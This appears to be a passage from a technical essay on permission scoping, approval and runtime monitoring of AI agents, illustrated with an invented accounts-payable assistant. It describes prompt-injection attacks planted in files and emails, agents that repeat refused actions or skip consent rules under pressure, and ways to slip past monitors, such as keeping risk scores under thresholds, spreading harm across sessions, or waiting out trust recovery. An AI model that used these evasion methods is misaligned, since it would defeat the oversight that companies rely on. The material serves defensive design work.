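where $c' \preceq c$ means that $c'$ has the same effect as $c$ and no broader scope. The harness drops the rest of the request. It then checks each tool call against the capabilities of the sub-agent that makes it.

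Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs using the model qwen3.5-flash. They planted instructions in five places, including test output, source comments and a file of agent instructions. Three trials of each combination gave 75 runs per set of permissions:

| Permissions | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
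| One standard list of prohibitions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The standard prohibitions hardly helped because the attacks used ordinary project operations, which nobody would put on a list of prohibitions. All three attacks that succeeded under CapScope came through the agent instructions file and stayed within the ceiling. Bouras and colleagues explain that a sub-agent can be given broader permissions than its job requires, or injected text can influence which permissions the main agent requests for it.

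CapScope more than doubled the mean time, partly because the model kept trying after a refusal. The model proposed the attack in 34 runs and repeated it in 27 of them. In two of the seven failed repairs, the prediction had left out a write permission that the repair needed.

CapScope lets a user approve a missing permission, which it treats as a new minting step. Bouras and colleagues turned off these approvals for their experiments and chose small repairs, which seldom need a file that nobody foresaw. The results are good evidence for separating the permissions of sub-agents, at least with this model, but they don't test how well users would judge requests for more permissions.

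### Who should judge a widening?

Progent's solver can detect that a request would widen the policy, but not whether the task justifies the change. A deployer can leave that decision to fixed rules, a learned judge or a person.

Persuasive text can't change the result of a fixed rule. The same request always gets the same answer, and the controller can read the rules in advance. Progent, for example, can automatically approve expansions for tools that read only trusted local data. But fixed rules are a poor way to judge relevance. When the billing agent wants to use a new address, a rule can check it against a list but can't determine whether the address provides the same sales figures or adds a risky source of data.

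A language model can often judge whether a task justifies a change in permissions, but an attacker may be able to manipulate the model. Xiang and colleagues therefore propose limiting what it sees. The model would receive a structured record of the task and the proposed change, without the email or web page that prompted the change, and would decide only whether the task justifies it. An instruction planted in the email or web page would then not reach the model directly.

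This protection is incomplete. The structured record may contain a web address or supplier's name that the attacker chose, and a model that has read the attacker's text may have drafted the change. Removing the original text can also remove evidence of fraud, such as odd wording in an email. Xiang and colleagues accept that a learned judge can't provide a full formal guarantee and aim to make attacks harder. Their position paper doesn't test how often such a judge would be wrong.

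Coding products already use learned judges, but mostly for individual actions rather than lasting policy changes. The newsletter article *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* describes a classifier that Anthropic isolates from the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that this classifier may still allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or the classifier lacks context about the user's systems.

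OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox and must ask permission before acting outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate agent can answer these requests instead of the user, while the sandbox's limits stay the same. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says this reviewer receives the planned action and recent context. If that context includes text from outside sources, an attacker can reach this reviewer more directly than the judge that Xiang and colleagues propose.

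OpenAI reports that its reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to cross the boundary. The reviewer therefore seldom interrupts work, but the approval rate doesn't measure whether it stops dangerous requests. OpenAI tested safety separately, partly on synthetic cases, because its own traffic contains too few dangerous requests.

The best argument for asking a person is that some decisions depend on what the user or the company wants. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a bug report that tells a coding agent to download and run a script to reproduce the bug. Running the script is relevant to the task, but the company has to decide whether to accept the risk of running a stranger's code. Even a perfect model couldn't work out a preference that nobody had expressed. The weakness of human review is that reviewers stop paying attention.

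### What happens when people approve too often

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to a March figure from Anthropic cited in Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added Auto Mode to Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 3% were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 97%.

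A direct test of people's attention gave more worrying results. Hyrax reports that testers in Anthropic's comparison blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance didn't decline during a session.

These figures are a strong argument against asking programmers to approve every command. But they come from the company that sells the classifier, and a controller who considers a few payments a week may be more careful than a programmer who has just answered 50 prompts. The classifier also missed 11% of the dangerous commands. If an agent tried a dangerous command five times and the classifier's errors were independent, there would be a 44% chance that at least one attempt got through. Errors on similar requests are probably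 not independent, but agents repeated refused actions in CapScope's runs. In Claude Code, repeated refusals eventually prompt the user, so a tired person may have to decide the cases that the classifier kept refusing.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and approve individual prompts by reflex, but plans may simply give people more to disagree with. Either way, it makes sense to ask the user about the whole task at the start, as Xiang and colleagues suggest, although this can't cover a log file that nobody knows about yet.

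US officials at a conference on 21 October 2026 disagreed about whether AI agents need constant human involvement (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to restrict agents' privileges, monitor the agents continuously and have them report back to employees.

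A person can partly address both concerns by reviewing requests to widen the assistant's permissions, rather than every action. The assistant can prepare payments to registered suppliers without asking, while the controller considers the request about the roofer. This works only if the original limits suit the ordinary work, because otherwise requests to widen them become routine too.

The controller could also let a learned judge make some decisions, such as approving temporary access to delivery records that the ceiling already covers. Only the controller could raise the ceiling. This arrangement is still risky, since all three successful attacks on CapScope stayed within the ceiling. The controller should therefore let the judge decide only about permissions whose misuse the company could tolerate.

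### One payment to the roofer

The roofer's invoice is for £4,800. When the assistant tries to prepare the payment on Tuesday morning, the harness blocks it because the account isn't in the register. The assistant then asks for permission.

The harness writes the description of the request from its own records. It lists the current limit, the proposed change, the invoice number, the amount, and the fact that the account number came from an outside email. It leaves out the assistant's explanation of why the payment is urgent, because the invoice may have influenced that explanation. Fixed rules check that the company hasn't already paid this invoice and that the amount is below the limit for exceptions, and they can reject the request but can't approve it.

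The controller asks the warehouse manager whether the work is finished, then phones the roofer on the number in the signed repair contract to confirm the account. The controller approves less than the assistant requested:

| | Requested by the assistant | Granted by the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Prepare payments | Prepare one payment |
| Recipient | The roofer, at any account | The account confirmed by phone |
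| Amount | Up to £10,000 | Exactly £4,800 |
| Purpose | Emergency repairs | The invoice for the roof |
| Expiry | End of the month | 5 p.m. today, or when used |

If $C$ is the usual ceiling, $g$ is this one payment and $T$ is 5 p.m., the ceiling at time $t$ is

$$C_t = \begin{cases} C \cup \{g\} & \text{if } t < T \text{ and } g \text{ is unused},\\ C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The controller has to authorise the change from $C$ to $C \cup \{g\}$. Changing back narrows the permissions, so the harness does it automatically, even if the controller has forgotten the grant.

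Broader temporary grants would save time but increase the risk of theft. Codex users can approve an action once or that type of action for the whole session. Keeper's *Agentic Privilege Elevation policy*, which describes a commercial access-control product, includes an option not to ask again for a set number of hours. If the controller used such an option for payments outside the register, a forged invoice arriving during those hours would need no approval. Adding the roofer to the register would widen the assistant's permissions further, because it could then prepare payments for later invoices in the roofer's name.

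Itamar Apelblat, who co-founded a company that sells security for AI agents, warns that agents often keep permissions long after the task has ended. Apelblat's *The role of intent in securing AI agents* proposes activating permissions only when an agent's declared purpose matches one approved by the company using the agent. This helps only if the harness can check the purpose. An attacker could persuade the assistant to describe almost any payment as "emergency repairs", but the harness can compare an invoice number with the one in the grant.

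At 11.20 the assistant submits the payment. The harness checks every field against the grant again and marks the grant as used before it contacts the bank. If the connection fails, the grant stays used until somebody finds out whether the bank made the payment, as in Agent libOS. The assistant may pass the grant to a sub-agent, but the harness has to keep a single count of the grant's uses, or two sub-agents could each make the payment.

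When the roofer sends another invoice the next month, the harness refuses it and the controller receives a new request. After several such requests, the controller may decide to add the roofer to the register.

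## What should a monitor measure when normal behaviour keeps moving?

Suppose Hartley Plumbing and Hartley Plastics are both in the company's supplier register, and the accounts-payable assistant reads an invoice from one and prepares a payment to the other. The payment passes every check described so far, because the account is in the register, its number came from a trusted source, the amount is below the limit and the data goes only to the accounting system. The assistant can also do harm through many small choices that are each defensible. If it always pays a few days early, no single payment is wrong, but the company may run short of cash.

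*Bounded Agents* (2026) traces part of this problem to ordinary access control, which judges each request separately against a fixed policy. An agent can stay within its permissions while doing things unrelated to its task or combining permitted actions into a forbidden result. Monitors usually look for such harm by comparing an agent's recent and past behaviour, which is difficult when a change to the prompt, memory or tools can suddenly shift that behaviour.

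### How a baseline goes stale

A baseline is a statistical description of an agent's past behaviour, and a monitor raises an alarm when an action looks unusual compared with it. In an invented example, an assistant takes 5,000 actions a day, two of which are real incidents. The monitor flags both, along with 1% of the harmless actions, and a reviewer has time to check 60 alarms a day. Then an update to the payment tool requires a separate validation call before each payment. These calls are harmless, but they are missing from the baseline, so the monitor now flags 6% of harmless actions.

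| | Before the update | After the update, old baseline |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 50 | 300 |
| Real incidents among the alarms | 2 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 26 | 1 in 151 |
| Chance that the reviewer, checking 60 alarms at random, misses both incidents | 0% | 64% |

Lowering the monitor's sensitivity until it raises about 50 alarms again would help the reviewer only if the real incidents looked stranger than the validation calls. But a payment to the wrong Hartley looks ordinary.

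A separate baseline for each version of the configuration would work better. When the payment tool changes, the monitor stops comparing payments with those made under the old version, and people review more alarms until it has enough new data. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, 302 alarms take about ten hours a day, compared with less than two hours before the update. Suppose the monitor needs three days of reviewed actions before it treats validation calls as normal. The update then adds about 25 hours of review in total, and the number of alarms returns to 52 on the fourth day.

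A company could do this for one update, but not if updates come every few days. The monitor should therefore start a new baseline only for the actions that a change could affect. An update to the payment tool needn't reset the baseline for supplier look-ups, though a new system prompt might affect every action.

The monitor should also learn only from actions that a person has reviewed, or it may learn to treat an attack as normal. A baseline that updates itself continuously has the same weakness. Suppose spending with one supplier rises by 3% a week, and the monitor raises an alarm only when spending is more than 5% above the previous week's. Spending would more than quadruple in a year without an alarm. Also comparing each week's spending with that of a fixed earlier week would reveal the rise.

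Separate baselines also depend on somebody noticing the change. *Tool Behavior Drift* (2026), a blog post, describes a search service that starts to favour newer results over relevant ones while its schema stays the same. An agent that falls back on another source when the best result scores below 0.4 may then use that source less often and give worse answers, even though nobody has changed its configuration.

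Some measurements are less sensitive to changes in the agent. The order and number of tool calls depend on the prompt and the tools, so they shift with almost every edit. Total payments to each supplier, duplicate payments and payments to recently changed bank accounts depend mainly on what the company buys. A monitor should give more weight to these payment measurements, because a new version of a tool is less likely to explain a sudden change in them.

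The company can also check a random sample of payments against the original invoices. This check needs no baseline. If the assistant pays the wrong supplier 2% of the time, a sample of 100 payments has an 87% chance of including at least one such error. Random checks often miss rare incidents, though. A sample of 50 from the 5,000 daily actions would have only a 2% chance of including either of the two incidents.

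### Three signals and how to respond to them

A monitor should report attempted breaches of fixed limits, changes to the configuration and shifts in behaviour within the limits separately. If it adds them into one risk score, hundreds of harmless validation calls can hide a single attempt to pay a stranger. They also call for different responses:

| Signal | Example | First response | If it continues or nobody can explain it |
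|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted breach of a fixed limit | The assistant asks to pay an account outside the register | Refuse and log the request | End the task and suspend the payment tool |
| Change in the configuration | The digest of the payment tool's definition changes | Log the change and start a new baseline; suspend the tool if the change widens its approval | Suspend the agent |
| Shift in behaviour within the limits | Payments to recently changed accounts double | Send more payments to a person | Lower the payment limit or suspend the payment tool |

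A monitor can detect an attempted breach without a baseline, because the rule is the same whatever the assistant did last month. The harness has blocked the payment, but whatever caused the request may still be in the prompt and may cause a permitted action next. One attempt doesn't prove an attack, since the roofer's genuine invoice also led to a refused request, but repeated attempts are more worrying. *ClawSentry* (2026) describes a monitor that records refused effects, so that an agent can't get the same effect by renaming a command or switching tools. It handles exact repeats with fixed rules and sends doubtful cases for closer examination.

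The right response to a configuration change depends on whether someone can account for it. If the developer's release notes list the edit, a log entry may be enough. If the system prompt has changed and no developer changed it, the company should stop the agent until it finds out who did.

Shifts within the limits are the hardest to judge, so a graded response suits them. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026) describes a system that, as risk rises, first adds a warning to the prompt, then blocks high-risk tools, and then stops the agent from starting sub-agents. The warning is the weakest step because the model can ignore it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance from AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and the SANS Institute (a security training organisation). The guidance recommends circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent when it crosses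 a threshold, on the grounds that an agent shown a warning won't stop to reconsider as a person would.

For a serious incident, the same guidance recommends acting on four layers at once: revoking credentials and suspending sessions, blocking outgoing traffic, disabling tools and freezing the agent's state, and restricting data while increasing logging. All four would be needed if the accounts-payable assistant started sending supplier data to a stranger. But if payments to recently changed accounts double, it may only mean that several suppliers have switched banks, and shutting everything down would delay every other payment.

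Automatic responses shouldn't loosen a limit. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) warns that if a system relaxes its thresholds after a violation, an attacker can cause violations on purpose until the thresholds no longer constrain it. Some designs restore an agent's freedom after a quiet period. In PRISM, signs of risk expire. *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, gives each session a trust score that falls after anomalies and recovers slowly. If the score falls too far, the session is suspended until the user reauthorises it. Recovery is acceptable if it never takes the agent beyond the limits somebody originally approved. But an attacker can wait for it, so serious suspensions should last until a person lifts them.

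### Agent Behavioral Contracts

A company can also write down what it expects of an agent instead of inferring it from the agent's past behaviour. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes a four-part contract that a program checks at every step. Preconditions, such as the supplier register being available, must hold before the agent starts. Invariants are rules about the agent's state, such as never revealing personal data. Governance rules restrict its actions, for example by limiting how much it may spend. Recovery rules set out the response to a violation, from prompting the model again to calling a person.

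Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard one breaches the contract, but the agent may break a soft one if it recovers in time. A "soft invariant" is therefore not an invariant in the sense used so far.

Because models are unpredictable, the contract sets a minimum probability of compliance. Let $H_t$ and $S_t$ be the shares of hard and soft rules that the agent keeps at step $t$ of a session that runs to step $T$. If the preconditions hold, the agent $(p,\delta,k)$-satisfies the contract when

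$$\Pr[H_t = 1 \text{ for all } t \le T] \ge p$$

and

$$\Pr\big[\forall t:\ S_t < 1-\delta \Rightarrow \exists t' \in \{t,\dots,\min(t+k,T)\}:\ S_{t'} \ge 1-\delta\big] \ge p.$$

With $p = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $k = 3$, at least 95% of sessions must be free of hard-rule violations. In at least 95%, the agent must also recover within three steps whenever it keeps fewer than 90% of the soft rules. But if one of ten soft rules is to compare the supplier's name with the name on the invoice, the assistant can skip that comparison in every session and still satisfy the contract, because it keeps the other nine.

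Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that has a 99% chance of keeping its rules at each step. Its chance of getting through 100 steps without a violation is only 37%. If recovery corrects 95% of violations, the chance that no violation remains uncorrected is at least

$$1 - 100 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 95\%.$$

Unlike the first percentage, the second allows violations as long as the agent corrects them. An assistant can apologise for a rude email, but prompting the model again won't bring back money sent to the wrong firm. The calculation also assumes that violations are independent, but one forged note in memory could cause the same violation many times.

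The contract also includes a drift score. If $C_t$ is the weighted share of all rules the agent keeps, the score is

$$D_t = w_c(1-C_t) + w_d\,\text{JSD}(P_t, P_{\text{ref}}).$$

$P_t$ is the mix of actions the agent has taken recently, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the mix in an earlier session that followed the rules. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between them, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no action in common. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses default weights of $w_c = 0.6$ and $w_d = 0.4$.

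The second term is meant to give early warning of trouble, but it can rise when nothing is wrong and miss the most serious errors. Suppose half of the assistant's actions in the reference session were look-ups and half were payments. After the tool update, look-ups, validation calls and payments make up a third each. The divergence is then 0.19 and the drift score rises from 0 to 0.08, although the assistant is doing the same work as before. If the assistant instead starts paying Hartley Plastics for Hartley Plumbing's invoices, the mix of actions doesn't change, so a monitor that counts actions by tool records no divergence.

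### The drift bound and the experiments

Bhardwaj's main theorem is about how far drift can go. It assumes that the drift score follows the equation

$$dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which behaviour drifts without enforcement, $\gamma$ is the strength of the correction, and $\sigma\,dW$ is random variation. Drift pushes the score up, and correction pulls it back down, more strongly as the score rises. In the long run, the score varies around an average of $\alpha/\gamma$, with variance $\sigma^2/2\gamma$. The probability that it exceeds this average by at least $\eta$ is at most $\exp(-\gamma\eta^2/\sigma^2)$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the average is 0.2.

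The mathematics is standard, but the result holds only if the rates stay constant and $P_{\text{ref}}$ remains a good basis for comparison. A configuration change can violate both conditions. If an update doubles $\alpha$, the average doubles too. The result also requires correction to grow with drift, but Bhardwaj's software corrects the agent only after it breaks a soft rule. If the mix of actions shifts without a violation, the software may issue an alert but doesn't correct the shift. The theorem also states that average drift stays below 1 when $\gamma > \alpha$, but this adds little because the score can't exceed 1 anyway.

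Bhardwaj tested contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Compliance with hard rules was 88% to 100%, and the bound on drift was below 0.27. Frontier models recovered from every soft violation, while the weakest model recovered from 17%.

The main comparison can't show how much of this came from enforcement. Only the agents with contracts saw the rules in their prompts, so some of the difference may come simply from telling the model what to do. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models tested, also judged whether the agents had kept the rules. Bhardwaj reports that contract checking takes 10 milliseconds per action, which is realistic only for simple comparisons. GPT-4o-mini's judgments take much longer.

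The result for hard rules also supports keeping the most important limits outside the contract. In these experiments the software logged hard violations without trying to correct them. A payment gateway that refuses unregistered accounts would block every payment to them, so 88% would be a poor result for that rule. Such contracts are more useful for things the company can't enforce exactly, such as whether the assistant explains a delayed payment politely.

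The sequel is more explicit about the effect of change. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that a reliability certificate applies only to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that were tested, and doesn't carry over to a model upgrade.

Their experiments also matter to a company that uses one model to monitor another. In 18,000 trials, one agent passed work to another. When both agents ran the same small Mistral model and either one failed, both failed 90% of the time. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced this overlap, but choosing one from a different company made no further measurable difference. The experiments didn't test monitors, but a monitor that runs on the assistant's own model may well make the same mistake about the two Hartleys.

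### Rules about whole sequences of actions

A company can sometimes write a rule against a harmful pattern even if no single action reveals it. For example, the harness could block payments to a supplier whose bank details changed earlier in the same session, or cap the total paid to one supplier in a week, which would catch a large payment split into small ones.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define such rules as functions of four things: the agent $A$, the steps it has taken so far $P_i$, the action it proposes $s^*$, and facts $\Sigma$ that the system records about all its agents. Each policy $\pi_j$ returns a number from 0 to 1 for the probability that the action would violate it, and the system combines them:

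$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j \big(1 - \pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma)\big).$$

An ordinary permission check uses only the agent and the type of action, while a sequence rule also uses the earlier steps. In one example from Kaptein and colleagues, a high-risk agent needs human approval earlier in the sequence before it contacts anyone outside the company. Another example gives a graded score, which is 0.75 for sending anything outside if the most sensitive data the agent has read is at level 3 on a scale up to 4.

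That 0.75 is a convenient number, not a measured probability. The formula also treats policies as independent, so two policies that describe the same danger and each return 0.5 give a combined score of 0.75. Kaptein and colleagues list risk calibration as an open problem and report no experiments. They expect most policies in practice to be yes-or-no rules, which avoid these problems. The harness doesn't have to reread the whole history for each decision, because a few running values, such as the total paid this week, are usually enough.

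There is some experimental evidence that sequence rules are needed. *Concordat* (2026) tested customer-service agents that were required to get a customer's explicit yes before changing an order or booking. When simulated customers pressured them, a standard agent broke this rule in 29 of 128 runs with a Claude Haiku model and in 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1. An agent that received the tools for making changes only after the customer had agreed never broke it. Neither agent broke the rule with cooperative customers, so a baseline from quiet sessions would have shown nothing wrong. The benchmark's own scores didn't reveal the violations either.

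A sequence rule can also stop protecting the company even though no one breaks it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) divides a contract into assumptions about the agent's surroundings and guarantees about its behaviour. In one example, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit, provided that another service supplies valid authorisations. If that service starts returning wrong limits after an update, the assumption fails, and anything the agent does then satisfies the contract. The monitor therefore has to check the assumptions as well as the agent's behaviour.

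The harness should assign the session's identity, so that the assistant doesn't decide when a sequence begins and ends. If the assistant could start a new session whenever it liked, it could reset any limit on the total paid per session. Spending limits should therefore also cover a period of time. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial product in which the customer decides what counts as a session. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) keeps the session's history in the component that enforces the rules, where the agents can't rewrite it, and uses information supplied by the agents only as supporting context.

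### Adding up small risks

Nobody can write a rule for every harmful sequence. Chitan (2026), in *Session Risk Memory (SRM)*, describes a program that adds up small signs of risk over a session. A separate program called ILION first gives each action a risk score $g_t$ between 0 and 1. SRM calculates a baseline $b$ from the first three actions and freezes it, then updates

$$R_t = 0.75\,R_{t-1} + 0.25\,\max(0,\ g_t - b).$$

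SRM blocks the session once $R_t$ reaches 0.20. If the agent's later actions all score 0.3 above the baseline, $R_t$ rises to 0.08, 0.13, 0.17 and 0.21, so SRM blocks the session at the fourth action. If they all score 0.19 above the baseline, $R_t$ approaches 0.19 and never reaches the threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can therefore avoid being blocked by keeping each action's score just under 0.20 above the baseline.

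Each session gets its own baseline, so an update between sessions can't make the baseline out of date. But three actions are very little evidence to base it on, and an attack that starts with the first action raises the baseline for the rest of the session. Chitan leaves such attacks to ILION.

Chitan tested the system on 80 invented sessions, half of them attacks, such as slowly copying customer data to an outside address. ILION alone detected all 40 attacks and wrongly blocked 2 of the 40 harmless sessions. With SRM added, the system still detected every attack and blocked no harmless sessions, but detection took an average of 4.45 actions instead of 4.05. The benchmark therefore contains no attack that only SRM could detect, and the difference between two false alarms and none could easily be due to chance.

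These results are also inconsistent with Chitan's description of the combined system, which is said to block a session if either program would. Such a system couldn't raise fewer false alarms or detect attacks later than ILION alone. The reported figures probably describe SRM on its own.

An attacker can also spread the harm over many sessions. Giving a language model all the logs at once doesn't solve this, according to *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026). In its tests, the logs were at most about 133,000 tokens long and the model could accept a million, but it still missed attacks because there was so much harmless activity around them. It found more when another program first selected a limited number of events for it to read. For the assistant, that program might select changes to bank details, refused requests and first payments to new accounts.

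### What to record with each action

A monitor will miss some incidents, so the company needs records good enough to investigate them later. An entry saying that the assistant paid Hartley Plastics £1,240 is not enough. To determine why, an investigator has to know what configuration was running at that moment:

| Recorded with the payment | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model and system prompt | Whether the errors began with an edit or an upgrade |
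| Digests of the tool definitions the model received | Whether a new field or tool was available |
| Documents and memories in the prompt, with their labels | Which other payments relied on the same false note |
| The grant and ceiling in force, with expiry times | Whether the assistant had authority at the time |
| The rule or person that allowed the payment | Whether a check failed or worked as designed |
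| The outcome, including "unknown" | Whether somebody has to ask the bank |

The list of recalled memories is especially useful. If the controller discovers that a note about a supplier came from a forged email, the company can find every payment the assistant made with that note in its prompt. Without the list, the company might have to recheck every payment since the assistant saved the note.

Most of these entries can be short identifiers. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) keeps shared limits in a separate document with its own version number, so that the rest of the specification can refer to it. A log can also refer to a document by its version number. A digest helps only if the company has also kept the original text, because nobody can recover a deleted prompt from its digest. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes signing both the policy documents and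 a receipt for each decision, so that later alterations can be detected.

Kaptein and colleagues add that policies should be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce a decision. They also compare a digest of the agent's definition with the approved one at the start of each task, and require a new registration whenever the definition changes. That works for prompts and tools, but the assistant's memory changes all day. If the digest covered its notes, the company would have to register the assistant again after almost every invoice. It is easier to record each action together with the notes the assistant used.

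These records contain bank details and whole emails, so sensitive data can leak from the log. It needs the same access limits as the supplier register, and the assistant should be able to add to it only through the harness.

### Why a log must never grant permission

Zhang's rule that no record counts as permission matters most when an approval has expired. The log still shows the roofer's payment after the approval for it expires, and a model that finds the entry might treat it as a precedent. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies agents that make lasting changes based on expired approvals.

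An attacker can also put text in the log, because the log has to include what the assistant read and requested. A forged invoice containing the words "the controller has approved this account" will appear there. If the harness took permissions from the log, anyone who could email the mailbox could grant themselves permissions.

A program can safely calculate current permissions from a list of past grants and withdrawals, as long as only the controller's approvals can add to that list. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tests a design close to this. A language model extracts each permission change from the conversation, then ordinary code adds it to a permanent record and calculates current permissions. The code applies the changes consistently, but the model can still extract the wrong change. The harness should therefore record the controller's decision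 from the approval page without using a model.

Past records can still justify more caution. In ClawSentry, the record of a refused action can make a later decision stricter, but only the operator can grant new permissions. *Faramesh* (2026) similarly lets policies use risk estimates based on past behaviour, but an action goes ahead only if the authorisation check allows it. After a year of correct payments, the controller may decide to raise the assistant's limit, but the harness shouldn't raise it automatically.

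### Thirty days of baseline data

The AWS and SANS guidance advises companies to start with their riskiest agents and collect at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning detection rules. A month suits some measurements. Many invoices fall due at the end of the month, so a monitor with only two weeks of data might flag the normal rush of payments as an attack.

But few agents keep the same configuration for that long. The accounts-payable assistant's prompt, skills, tools and memory all changed in its first month. If changes arrive at random, once a week on average, the chance of 30 days without one is 1.4%. By the time the company tunes its rules, most of the data may describe configurations it no longer runs.

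AWS's *Agentic security*, a post about the same guidance, partly recognises this and calls for "living baselines that adapt as agents evolve". It doesn't explain how to update such a baseline without also counting an attack or a slow decline as normal. AWS sells GuardDuty, a monitoring product that it says already provides this kind of detection.

The company could instead choose a separate period for each measurement. It can collect a month or more of data on payment totals and due dates, since these depend little on the assistant's configuration. For tool calls and rule-following, the number of observations under the current version matters more than the number of days. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that a test that can stop early needs about 58 sessions to distinguish an agent that keeps its contract 95% of the time from one that keeps it 85% of the time. A standard fixed-size test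 needs 184. At 40 sessions a day, the assistant would need two to five days, depending on the test. Rarer failures would take much longer to measure.

As Help Net Security points out, the riskiest agents are already working while the company collects its data. In the meantime, the guidance relies on refusing every tool call that no rule allows, which requires no knowledge of normal behaviour. The assistant could still pay the wrong Hartley. The controller could reduce this risk by lowering the assistant's payment limit after each major change and having a person check larger payments until the new baseline is ready.

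## Which changes should send the agent back for review?

By the end of its first month, the accounts-payable assistant has an edited prompt, a new skill, a changed payment tool and notes on forty suppliers. If the company that hosts its model then announces that it will replace the model, the controller has to decide whether the original approval still covers the assistant. The answer depends on what makes an agent the same agent after it changes.

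### Three ways to identify an agent

The strictest method compares digests of the whole configuration. If $\kappa_0$ is the approved configuration and $\kappa_t$ the current one, the agent is the same only if

$$h(\kappa_t) = h(\kappa_0).$$

A company could instead compare the agent's limits and its accountable owner, the person who answers for what it does. If $C$ is the ceiling and $o$ the owner, the agent is the same as long as

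$$C_t \subseteq C_0 \quad\text{and}\quad o_t = o_0.$$

Qin and colleagues prefer to base an agent's identity on limits. They argue that an identity based on a digest of the agent's weights or program becomes invalid the first time the agent is updated in the field.

The company could also compare behaviour. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, discusses this as one way to help decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new model in EU law. It considers comparing models' overall abilities or their answers to individual questions, and also indirect measures based on how somebody altered the model. For an agent, let $b_t(x_i)$ be what it does on test case $x_i$. It is the same if it acts differently on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of $n$ cases:

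$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[b_t(x_i)\neq b_0(x_i)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

These methods disagree about ordinary changes to the assistant:

| Change | Same configuration | Same limits and owner | Same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant saves a note about a supplier | Different agent | Same agent | Probably the same, unless a test case involves that supplier |
| The developer adds the discount rule to the prompt | Different agent | Same agent | Different on invoices that offer a discount |
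| The host replaces the model | Same agent, unless the digest includes the model's version | Same agent | Unknown until somebody runs the tests |

The configuration digest is a poor guide to which changes need review. It changes with every saved note but could stay the same when the model is replaced, because the configuration doesn't include the weights.

Comparing limits works well for the note, but it doesn't account for how often the assistant makes mistakes within them. Suppose it prepares 600 payments a month, each up to £10,000, and gets one in 300 wrong. Its two monthly errors could cost at most £20,000 if nobody caught them. If a new model gets one in 30 wrong, its 20 errors could cost up to £200,000, although the limit on each payment is the same. The controller may have accepted that limit only because errors were rare.

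Tests can reveal such a difference, but the company should compare the results invoice by invoice, because the pass rate can stay the same even when there are new errors. It should also run the old model on the tests twice, while that model is still available, to learn how many differences are due to chance. Even then, an error that affects one invoice in a thousand has a 61% chance of not appearing in 500 tests.

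The company therefore needs all three comparisons. A digest that includes the model's version can show that something has changed. The limits determine whether the agent needs new authority, and the tests help show whether it still does its job well enough.

### Planned changes in EU law

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. The provider, the organisation that releases the system under its own name or puts it into use, must first show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements for areas such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. The assistant probably isn't high-risk, since the Act doesn't list paying suppliers as a high-risk use, but the Act's approach to change is still useful.

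Under point 23 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, a change made after release is a substantial modification if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. Such a change requires a new assessment, so a provider can avoid some later assessments by planning changes at the start. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice.

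The European Commission's *Recital 128* is broader than the definition because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding, so it is unclear how much weight a provider should give that wording.

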